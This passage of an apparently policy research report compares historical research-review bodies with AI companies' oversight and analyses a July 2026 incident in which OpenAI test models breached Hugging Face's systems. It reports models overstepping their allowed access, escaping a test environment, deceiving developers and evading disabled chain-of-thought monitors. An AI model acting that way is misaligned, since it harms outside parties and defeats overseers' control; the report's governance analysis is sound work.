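| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Serious disruption to critical infrastructure | No separate deadline | 2 days |
| Theft of a model | 15 days, if it leads to death or injury | 5 days |
| Death or injury after developers lose control of a model | 15 days | 10 days for a death, 15 for serious harm to health |
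| A model deceives its developer to get around controls | 15 days | No separate deadline |

In California, deceptive behaviour in a test designed to provoke it does not count as an incident. This is sensible, because companies would otherwise have a reason not to look for such behaviour.

Signatories were supposed to follow the EU code from August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce it until August 2026. From that date, the AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect at the start of 2027, is similar to California's law but requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours.

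The legislators mainly cited harms they foresaw. In SB 53's findings, they expressed concern that the capabilities of advanced AI could lead to hacking, biological attacks or loss of control. The AI Act's broader definition of systemic risk includes both actual and "reasonably foreseeable" effects. Neither law was a response to an AI catastrophe, although criminals were already using AI in cyberattacks.

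The legislators could also draw on the companies' own predictions. GovAI writes that company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules. Congress similarly built on existing committees when it required review boards in 1974, but by then the Tuskegee study had shown what could go wrong without effective review.

### Proposals modelled on older committees

Neither law requires a company to have anything like an IRB. *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Jordan, 2019) proposed such a committee four years before the first safety framework. Jordan, then at Virginia Tech, thought biosafety committees were the best model because they deal with the most uncertain science. Under the proposal, each institution would have a committee of at least seven people, including one outsider, and a federal committee would review the riskiest work.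 Institutions would file assurances with the government, and a public register would list their projects.

The proposal sorts AI systems into four risk groups, as biologists do with germs:

| Group | Expected harm | Example | Usual review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A game that adjusts to the player | Notify the local committee |
| 2 | Limited, if people take precautions in time | Diagnostic software that erodes doctors' own skills | Local approval before starting |
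| 3 | Significant, so developers should prepare countermeasures alongside the system | An AI that forms emotional bonds with people | Local and federal review |
| 4 | Irreparable, with no countermeasure in sight | A superintelligent system that copies itself beyond human control | Local and federal review |

Matching review to risk would spare most researchers a long process. But the risk groups fit programs built for one purpose better than the general models of 2026, which can help with games, diagnoses and cyberattacks. A biosafety committee can also look up a known germ's risk group, but nobody knows what a new model can do until it is tested. The capability tests in safety frameworks are an attempt to solve that problem. Jordan also worried about older committees' faults, such as slow procedures and capture by powerful interests.

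A corporate ethics board would be easier to set up, because it needs no new law. Its effect depends on how the company designs it:

- The company has to decide what the board is responsible for. It might advise the directors, oversee releases or interpret the company's principles.
- It can keep the board inside the company or create a separate legal entity. A separate body is more independent, and a contract can make its decisions binding.
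- It has to choose members with enough expertise and settle how they reach decisions.
- It also has to give them adequate resources.

Google's council had no binding power. Meta's Oversight Board can make binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, and is paid for by a trust that Meta funds, through a separate company. Anthropic's trust chooses directors, which gives it influence over every major decision without having to review any of them. Even a well-designed board may achieve little if the directors it advises care mainly about profit.

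Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, draw on internal auditing in finance instead. Internal auditors check whether an organisation's controls work, and report directly to its board. At an AI company they could examine whether the tests of a model reveal its real abilities, whether the surrounding security and monitoring work in practice, and whether executives follow the approval process. Gomez and colleagues credit Schuett, who argued for internal audit in 2024, as among the first to propose it for AI companies. The EU code gives the idea some support by requiring companies to assign responsibility for checking their risk management and to report the results to the board.

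The main advantage of internal auditors is that they could see incident records, logs and unreleased systems. Gomez and colleagues found that outside checks concentrate on particular models and safeguards, and largely miss the risks of internal use before release. Internal auditors would have to work fast, because the leading companies release a major model about every 110 days. They would also have a conflict of interest, because they would be auditing the executives they work for. Auditors check whether staff follow a procedure, but would not normally decide whether an experiment should happen, so they would complement a review committee rather than replace one.

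A more unusual proposal would apply parts of IRB review to experiments on AI systems themselves. It has two aims. One is to avoid mistreating AIs if they turn out to have interests that matter morally. The other is to give future AIs reason to trust people who offer them deals, since researchers who constantly deceive AIs in tests may find that a real offer looks like another test. A company could adopt the policy voluntarily, perhaps with these elements:

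- An AI could refuse a small share of experiments, such as 1 percent.
- Someone outside the research team would watch for signs of distress and could pause the work.
- Researchers would avoid false offers and would explain a deception afterwards where that was practical.

Human research ethics does not transfer neatly to AI. An AI with harmful aims might refuse the experiments that would expose them, and many safety tests work only if the model does not know it is being tested. IRBs sometimes permit deception for a similar reason. Supporters of the idea do not think current models are likely to be able to suffer, but they want to work out the policy before anyone has strong evidence of mistreatment. Adopting such a policy now would be proactive in nearly every sense, but it might also be premature and could slow research that protects people.

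### Whether the companies acted early

The safety frameworks were proactive in the basic sense, if one treats catastrophic risks from AI as their own field. OpenAI acknowledged that it might need significant safeguards against harms that had "never been realized". It also required that a harm be new, which excludes disasters that people could already cause with the tools of 2021. On the strictest reading, which also counts scandals in related fields, the companies were late, because the scandal over Facebook's emotion experiment was nine years old when Anthropic published its first policy. The companies may also have hoped to influence regulation they expected, as the molecular biologists did in the 1970s.

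It is harder to say whether the groups behind the frameworks count as oversight bodies. Executives can overrule their advisers, and a company can rewrite its policy when a promise becomes expensive to keep. Employees who object may not have a reliable way to say so. AIWI's *AI labs' internal channels*, a review of seven leading companies, found that the companies' channels for raising concerns varied widely in scope, independence and protection from retaliation.

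Weak formal powers do not by themselves disqualify an AI company's review group as an oversight body, since NIH's 1953 review groups and the RAC were also advisory. But the RAC discussed other institutions' work in public, whereas an AI company pays for, conducts and judges its own research, mostly in private. The Public Health Service was in much the same position with the Tuskegee study.

We think OpenAI's arrangements count as oversight of releases, because a standing group examined each major model and the board could reverse the result. Anthropic's count too, though its trust and board usually learn of a decision after executives have made it. The case is much weaker for experiments inside the companies. By July 2026 the companies had published rules for some internal models, but had not published a general requirement that someone other than the researchers approve a dangerous test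 before it began.

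## The July 2026 Hugging Face incident and the oversight that followed

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. They also got into parts of OpenAI's own research network and a few accounts on other services. OpenAI had two review bodies at the time, but when the first alarm came, on-call staff decided whether testing should continue.

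### The review bodies and the early warnings

According to OpenAI, its Safety Advisory Group, which judges whether a model's safeguards are adequate, and its board's Safety and Security Committee both helped review the incident. The company does not seem to have said whether either group considered the test before it began.

The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a review system built mainly around releases could easily miss it. But OpenAI's safety framework also covered some internal use. Within days, outside experts were saying that OpenAI might already have exceeded its own limits (Nolan 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*).

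OpenAI had turned off many of its usual protections to measure the models' full hacking ability. It also was not running its chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of danger. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the company's current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. It also found that the ordinary ChatGPT setup could make such behaviour over 100 times less likely. These checks suggest that the missing safeguards mattered a great deal, although OpenAI ran them on itself, after it knew what to look for.

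Staff had several chances to intervene. In late May an internal team noticed a model reaching the internet when it should not have. On June 27 a security tool raised an alarm, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff decided the test could continue. OpenAI opened a security incident on July 5 and made some repairs, but the leaders handling it did not grasp the significance of the models' actions. Hacking tests resumed on July 7, and the activity that led to the breach began the next day.

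Two employees had also complained months earlier to top executives, who, like those warned about the Tuskegee study, could have acted. In emails seen by The New York Times, the employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that executives told them the tests had to move quickly so that the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no further precautions.

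OpenAI's own account puts more weight on poor communication. The company accepts that it should have responded faster to some early signals, and that weaknesses in how staff escalated them contributed to the incident. In reply to the newspaper, it said that it was committed to safety and acted promptly on problems people reported. Both accounts could be true, but they suggest different remedies. If teams simply failed to pass on what they knew, better procedures might be enough. If executives knew that monitoring was thin and preferred speed, the company also needs someone who can overrule them. The employees may not have had this particular test in mind, but they had identified the right weakness.

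### OpenAI's review and its new rules

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI traced it to its own models on July 20 and said so publicly the next day (OpenAI, 2026). The Safety and Security Committee oversaw the company's review. Outsiders quickly asked for more information. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, wanted to know how AI companies use their own models internally, not just how they test products before release. John Schulman, a co-founder who had left the company, called for a detailed transcript.

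By the end of July OpenAI had named three outside organisations involved in the investigation. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, helped check OpenAI's reconstruction of events. METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI, investigated why the models behaved as they did and published their own report on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's. This process was much more open than Facebook's private review panel of 2014. But OpenAI chose the investigators, and it said METR and Redwood were examining the models' behaviour. In late August OpenAI was still reviewing how its own staff had handled the warnings.

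OpenAI announced several new requirements that month:

- Staff must run chain-of-thought monitoring on every training run or test in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading public model at the time, can use tools.
- The rule is broader for models of the Astra class, a more powerful group then in development, and covers all their work with tools.
- If a severe alert comes in and the responders cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.
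- A revised response plan will say who must deal with a warning, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

The 30-minute rule reverses the presumption of June 27, when staff let a suspicious test continue. It should also be easier to follow than a general instruction to be careful, because the people on call no longer have to prove that something is wrong. But all of these rules apply only once an experiment has started, and OpenAI still does not seem to have announced a general requirement to review dangerous tests beforehand.

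The company also paused training of its latest models for a time, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. By the end of September it had said it would not release one version, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视* (2026).

The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow brought a class action against OpenAI in a San Francisco court. Duball explains in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that they accuse the company of breaking California's law on computer access and fraud. They also argue that OpenAI cannot defend itself by saying the models acted on their own, and cite SB 53, the state's AI safety law. A ruling for them would give every AI company a financial reason to supervise its tests, regardless of its published policy.

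### The White House accord and its deadlines

On September 29, the heads of six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with President Donald Trump. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which later White House statements list as SpaceX. They promised to put internal controls on their models, have staff monitor those controls, admit independent auditors and have a board committee oversee all this. Trump called the accord "morally binding". He continued to oppose federal legislation, and Congress was deadlocked.

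The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) describes what each company agreed to do.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
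| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of the board meet and check whether the company is complying |

The companies face no penalty for missing any of these deadlines, and the auditors have no date by which they must finish. The wording of the last commitment is especially weak, since a company that fails to hold the meeting can say that it aimed to. Oddly, the companies will hire auditors a month before they have to settle their own standards, which the auditors would presumably check. OpenAI may have little to do to meet some of the deadlines, because it had a board committee and internal safety staff before the incident.

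People who audit technology companies have also criticised the accord. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the lack of safeguards on auditors a giant loophole, and *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) warns that careful firms could lose work to careless ones. Both auditors would probably gain from rules that favour established firms. Their concern is still reasonable, because a company that picks and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one, a weakness that commercial biosafety committees share.

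Opinions of the accord as a whole differ. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but one that leaves questions open. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the risks. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described the accord as a start. It could lead to firmer oversight, as the Surgeon General's 1966 grant condition did, but grant funding depended on that condition from the first day.

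### The federal testing centre

The independence of the government's own testing centre is also in question. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is an independent division of the Commerce Department. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that the White House had recently become involved in the centre's chain of command, and that officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House negotiated the accord, so it has an interest in the accord looking successful. All federal agencies answer to the president in some way, and closer contact might help the centre get its findings acted on. But an informal arrangement is harder to defend because it leaves few records of any pressure on the testers.

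### How much of this the incident caused

The incident was the main reason for OpenAI's new rules on monitoring and stopping tests, which correspond closely to what went wrong. It mattered less to the rewriting of the company's safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the rewrite both to the incident and to OpenAI's separate finding that Astra might reach its Critical threshold for hacking. The company had never worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, so it would have had to revise the framework soon anyway. OpenAI also said that many of the training methods it presented in August were "in development well before the incident".

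The government had also acted before the incident. In June, Trump signed an order that let companies give national security agencies early access to their most capable models for up to 30 days. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the scheme was voluntary and gave the government no power to block a launch.

AI companies also disclosed other incidents. The day before OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face breach, it described pausing another model because that model had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Anthropic revealed that its Claude models had breached three companies during testing, and Google and Meta disclosed similar cases. Meta's disclosure came after OpenAI's, so the Hugging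 Face incident may have led other companies to check their own records or made it easier for them to disclose what had happened. In October the federal task force took its first action, telling AI companies to report incidents. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, traces that action to a later incident, in which an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test.

Some of the pressure came from within the industry. By the time of the accord, several developers had called for slower development, most prominently Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Duball lists these calls and the run of security incidents as reasons concern had come to a head. The calls may have made the companies more willing to sign the accord, though it covers controls, audits and boards rather than the pace of development. According to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem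 Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Such access is a fair description of what happened at Hugging Face and in the other companies' incidents.

The government would probably have had some voluntary arrangement with the leading companies by the end of 2026 even without the July incident, since it already had one in June. But the June order was mainly about models approaching release. The September accord also covers what models do inside the companies, most likely because of the incident and the disclosures that followed.

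## What the historical record predicts for AI company review

In most earlier fields, compulsory review followed a scandal, and the fields that got it before one had advantages that AI companies only partly share. AI companies will probably have to get approval for their most dangerous tests from someone other than the researchers. But a federal law requiring this is unlikely before the middle of 2028, and the companies will probably run most of the review themselves.

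### Twelve earlier bodies

The table covers twelve bodies or groups of committees, roughly in the order they began. It shows the nearest notable scandal before each one, and marks scandals from a neighbouring field as related. It leaves out the technology companies' own panels. It also leaves out Sweden's animal committees, because the reasons they were set up are too obscure.

| Field | First committee | First requirement | First statute | Nearest earlier scandal | Trigger |
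|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, Britain | 1883 (private), 1913 (official) | 1876 (licences) | 1876 (licences) | 1874, Norwich demonstration | Norwich and the campaign after it |
| Medical isotopes, US | 1946 | 1946 | None found | 1920s, radium poisoning (related) | Scarce isotopes |
| People, US | 1953 | 1966 | 1974 | 1946–47, trial of German doctors | Needs of NIH's new hospital, including legal protection |
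| People, Britain | 1965 | 1966 (American grants), 1991 (health service) | None by 1991 | 1962, Pappworth's article | Liability at Porton Down, American money elsewhere |
| Animals, Canada | 1968 (national) | Not known | Not known | Uncertain | Study of 1963, reason unclear |
| Animals, US | By the 1970s | 1979 | 1985 | 1965–66, stolen pets | Public pressure, later Silver Spring |
| Recombinant DNA, US | 1974 | 1976 | None found | 1972, Tuskegee (related) | Biologists' own alarm |
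| Dangerous germs, Britain | 1975 | 1981 | None found | 1973, smallpox escape | The escape |
| Embryos, US | Late 1970s | By the late 1970s | None found | 1972, Tuskegee (related) | Unclear |
| Gene therapy, US | 1984 | 1985 | None found | 1980, Cline's experiment | Religious leaders' letter, then Cline |
| Embryos, Britain | 1985 | 1990 | 1990 | 1960s, Pappworth's exposures (related) | Fear of a ban |
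| Dual-use biology, US | 2004 | 2012 | None found | 2001, anthrax letters | Mousepox paper and the letters |

Only four of the twelve have a statute in the table, and all of those statutes except Britain's embryo law followed a scandal in the same field. When a field got oversight early, funders, suppliers or researchers usually set it up, and in several cases no legislature ever voted on it.

### How the count changes with the definition

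| Reading of "proactive" | Clearly early | Arguable | Total out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any scandal in the same field | Recombinant DNA; embryos in both countries | Isotopes; people in the US; animals in Canada; dual-use biology | 3 to 7 |
| Before any known harm from the technique | Recombinant DNA; embryos in both countries; gene therapy; dual-use biology | Isotopes | 5 or 6 |
| Before any scandal in a related field as well | None | None | 0 |

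Most of the arguable cases, such as NIH's hospital committees, depend on how broadly one defines the field. Canada's case is arguable because we lack evidence about what prompted the study.

Gene therapy fails the first reading but passes the second, because Martin Cline's experiment caused a scandal without apparently injuring his patients.

No oversight body passes the strictest reading of "before a scandal." A looser reading would disqualify a body only if its founders clearly had the related scandal in mind. Recombinant DNA oversight would then probably pass, since the first alarm about that research came before the Tuskegee story.

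The count also depends on moral views. Anyone who thinks that destroying an embryo is a serious wrong would drop both embryo cases, leaving recombinant DNA as the only clear example of early oversight. The count also changes with how we date oversight. If we use the first requirement instead of the first committee, American research on people is no longer an arguable case of early oversight, because the Brooklyn cancer-cell scandal came before the 1966 grant rule. If we use statutes, only one in four came before a scandal.

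### A rough estimate

Suppose a new field of research appears and this list is the only evidence about it. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the chance of a success in the next case is (k + 1)/(n + 2), where k is the number of successes in n earlier cases. This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the list, so a short run of identical results never produces certainty.

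On the basic reading, three of the twelve fields clearly had an oversight body before their first scandal, so the chance that the next field will too is (3 + 1)/(12 + 2), or about 29 percent. If all four arguable cases also count as successes, the chance rises to 57 percent. Even if the basic reading were beyond dispute, the same assumptions would leave a 90 percent range of about 11 to 49 percent for the underlying frequency.

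The rule also treats the cases as independent, and they were not. British hospitals copied an American grant rule, and the plans for reviewing gene therapy and dual-use biology both built on the recombinant DNA system. Combining related cases and classifying each group by its first body leaves six groups: people, animals, isotopes, DNA, embryos and dangerous germs. Only DNA and embryos are clearly early, so the rule gives 3/8, or 38 percent.

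The list probably misses some successes, because a committee that works may prevent a scandal, and historians have little reason to study a field in which nothing went wrong.

But a committee can also help create later scandals, because it sets a standard that people can then break. Hedgecoe describes how the inquiry into the Staffordshire baby trial compared research practices from around 1990 with what counted as best practice a decade later. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first babies with edited genomes. His work would have caused an outcry anywhere, but it also broke Chinese ministry regulations, and he went to prison (Vermeer, 2024, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*). The committee will look more far-sighted than it was if similar conduct had attracted no attention before the rules existed.

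The estimate therefore supports little more than the view that early oversight is possible but less common than late oversight. AI companies had safety frameworks before the Hugging Face breach, but they had not published a general requirement to review dangerous experiments in advance.

That incident counts as a scandal because the condemnation came from well outside the profession. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other groups told Senate leaders that AI companies could not be trusted to set the rules for public safety. The 29 percent figure is more relevant to AI research that has not yet had a scandal, such as experiments that might mistreat AI systems.

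### What the early cases had in common

Most of the early bodies had the backing of an organisation that controlled money or materials, such as NIH for recombinant DNA and the Atomic Energy Commission for isotopes. However, the Public Health Service had similar control over animal research and did not give animal committees real power until 1985. Such control seems to explain how quickly officials can make an idea binding once they want to, but not whether they will want to before a scandal.

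AI companies have no such funder. The nearest equivalent to the isotopes is the specialised chips used to train and run the models. Nvidia, the leading supplier, signed the White House accord, but the accord's main commitments don't include withholding chips from a company that breaks them.

Personal danger does not reliably lead to early oversight, though it helped to persuade the recombinant DNA researchers. The danger to people who worked with smallpox was much better established, yet Britain set up its advisory group only after a fatal escape. Embryo researchers organised early even though they were in no physical danger.

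If the worst predictions about AI are right, AI researchers are in as much danger as everyone else, but they can expect other people to bear much of the harm from ordinary failures. For example, Hugging Face had no part in the test that led to the breach of its systems.

Fear of lawsuits or legislation accompanied early oversight more consistently. It was present in British embryo research, at NIH's hospital and at Asilomar, but the records do not show it at the start of the American isotope scheme.

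AI companies face this kind of pressure. In September 2026, senators were discussing a law that would require the companies to take reasonable steps against catastrophic harm and let the commerce secretary demand proof (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

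*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled on the morning of the day the companies signed the accord. The companies therefore faced a weaker threat than the ban that British embryo researchers feared, but it may still have been enough to make voluntary promises attractive.

Nearly all the bodies had a scandal in a related field, so such a scandal cannot explain why some were set up early. For AI companies, that scandal was Facebook's experiment on its users' emotions, which did not lead them to adopt general prior review of dangerous tests. With only twelve cases and several overlapping conditions, nobody can separate the effects with much confidence.

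### How well the comparisons with AI hold up

In 2015 Grace asked how closely the Asilomar conference resembled efforts to prepare for advanced AI. She found that Asilomar shared several of the features that seemed to make preparing for AI unusually hard. The danger was fairly new and complicated to assess, and scientists could not safely learn about it by letting disasters happen. Most of the precautions, apart from better laboratory practice, would have been of little use if the danger had not been real.

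She also found two important differences. Eminent biologists led the effort on recombinant DNA, whereas AI researchers rarely led the work on AI risk. The biologists were also dealing with experiments they could already do, while most work on AI risk concerned dangers at least fifteen years away.

Both differences have since shrunk, so in these two respects Asilomar is a better comparison now than when Grace made it. August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, reports that more than 200 Nobel Prize winners joined the Vatican in July 2026 in calling for a global slowdown. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies later asked the US government to prepare a mechanism for a possible pause. Models that break into other companies' systems are also no longer a distant prospect.

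It is a worse comparison in other ways. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, suspects that agreement was easier in the 1970s because the field was small, and that competition and commercial pressure would make it harder today. Advanced AI has few firms but intense competition. Six chief executives can meet in one room, an advantage American universities never had. But Microsoft, Amazon and all the Chinese developers are not among the signatories, and each company can point to a rival as a reason not to accept a costly rule first.

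The speed of AI development makes the problem worse. NIH issued its guidelines almost two years after the biologists called for a moratorium. At the pace Gomez and colleagues give, a leading AI company would release six major models in that time, so if a committee took as long to write its rules, the models it wrote them for would be obsolete.

AI developers are also more secretive than the biologists were. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* argues that the biologists mostly collaborated across universities, while AI developers work for competing private companies that withhold details of how they train their models. The article misdates the origin of recombinant DNA technology, but it is right about this contrast. The biologists did have some commercial secrets too.

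August, who audits AI systems, describes a university chatbot that was supposed to answer general questions but had begun opening students' personal records. The engineers fixed the fault and kept no official record of it, because no rule required one. August learned of it only because the university had volunteered for an audit. An auditor has an interest in more audits, but the example shows how outsiders can fail to learn of a near miss even when no one tries to hide it.

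Vermeer, writing for the research organisation RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and concludes that none is a complete match. The best model depends on how AI develops. If dangerous systems need expensive hardware that governments can track, something like the international control of nuclear material might work. If AI poses little danger, governments could leave most of the rules to developers, as they did with the internet.

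Oversight is hardest when dangerous AI is cheap to build and copy, and Vermeer treats encryption as a warning for this case. The US government classed encryption products as munitions and reviewed them before export. Determined users abroad got strong encryption anyway, American software companies lost business, and the government largely dismantled the controls within a few years of a 1996 National Academies report that criticized them. Vermeer thinks that shared norms among researchers, like those in genetic engineering, might work better for this kind of AI.

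However, Vermeer sets biological weapons aside and so treats genetic engineering as having no dual use. The comparison therefore leaves out gain-of-function experiments, the research most like a hacking test.

Vermeer also predicted that a moratorium on AI research would fail unless people agreed about the risks. Even many who had signed a 2023 call for one ignored it. Vermeer thought an incident that made the public aware of catastrophic danger might change this. The Hugging Face breach partly tested that idea. OpenAI paused some of its training and six companies agreed to audits, but no general moratorium followed. The breach was serious but not catastrophic, so a worse incident could still lead to one.

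### Predictions that could fail

In these predictions, binding review means that someone other than the experimenters must approve a dangerous AI test before it starts, with a penalty for skipping that approval. The California and EU laws that Kodama and Chen summarise do not require such approval.

Congress will probably not require binding review before July 2028. The British animal law came two years after the Norwich demonstration, the National Research Act two years after the Tuskegee story, and the American laws on animal committees four years after the Silver Spring police raid. The same delays after July 2026 would put a federal AI law between mid-2028 and mid-2030. These delays may underestimate the wait, because many scandals led to no statute. Congress acted within a year on stolen pets, but that law required no committees.

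Politics also seems likely to delay a federal requirement. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, observes that members of the new Congress want to regulate AI but that any bill would have to survive a presidential veto. Londono, who favours light regulation, sees this as a reason for compromise. A federal requirement signed before July 2028 would prove the prediction of a delay wrong.

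Somebody other than Congress will probably act sooner, as the Public Health Service did with research on people. The most likely candidates are a state, the EU or a large customer that requires review in its contracts. Binding review of at least some AI tests seems more likely than not by the end of 2030. If no government or customer requires it by then, the comparison with earlier fields will have been misleading, perhaps because no funder has enough influence over the companies.

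The first binding rule will probably cover hacking tests of the most capable models and little else. Legislators tend to regulate the practice that caused the outcry, as they did with the theft of pets for research and, in Britain, the keeping of children's organs without consent. Wider coverage would come later, as new rules are added to existing ones.

Company review might also grow out of access controls. In a 2025 questionnaire, the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies whether staff must apply for temporary access to versions of a model that do not refuse requests, and show a legitimate research need. A company that already judges such applications could start judging the experiments too, much as the isotope committees gradually widened the scope of their reviews. A first rule that covered biological tests and automated AI research, or one that left out hacking tests, would count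 against this prediction.

The companies will probably run the committees themselves, with some outside members or auditors. In 1974 Congress chose local boards over a strong national one, and the current administration has made a similar choice. Duball describes the accord as continuing self-regulation, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms partly as telling the companies to police themselves.

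The government will have some role. The Director of National Intelligence chairs the task force that agreed on the accord's deadlines, according to Stan. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that President Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. If that board only gives advice, it will resemble the old Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee. The prediction will be wrong if the board, or any other body outside the companies, gets the power to refuse individual experiments.

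Finally, binding review will probably loosen if five years pass without a serious incident. NIH first relaxed its recombinant DNA rules after two and a half years, and exempted most of the work after five. Britain took longer to relax its embryo rules, but a 2008 law removed the ban on genetically modifying embryos used in research, as Progress Educational Trust notes. Committees that protect patients and animals mostly gained power over the same decades, because any ordinary study can hurt its subjects and new cases kept appearing. The DNA rules were meant to prevent a disaster that never happened, and AI review would have more in common with them.

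Looser rules would be harder to justify for AI. NIH relaxed its rules partly because scientists had learned more about one weak strain of bacteria, which stayed much the same from year to year. Five safe years with old AI models would be much weaker evidence that a new one is safe. Pressure to loosen the rules would also come from competition, not just evidence, and Anthropic has already dropped its unconditional promise to pause, less than three years after making it. Congress could also weaken review by replacing strict state laws with a milder federal one.

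If regulators kept prior approval at full strength through five years without a serious incident, that would count against the prediction. If they relaxed it soon after a serious incident, the explanation would also be wrong, because competition would have mattered more than the absence of harm.
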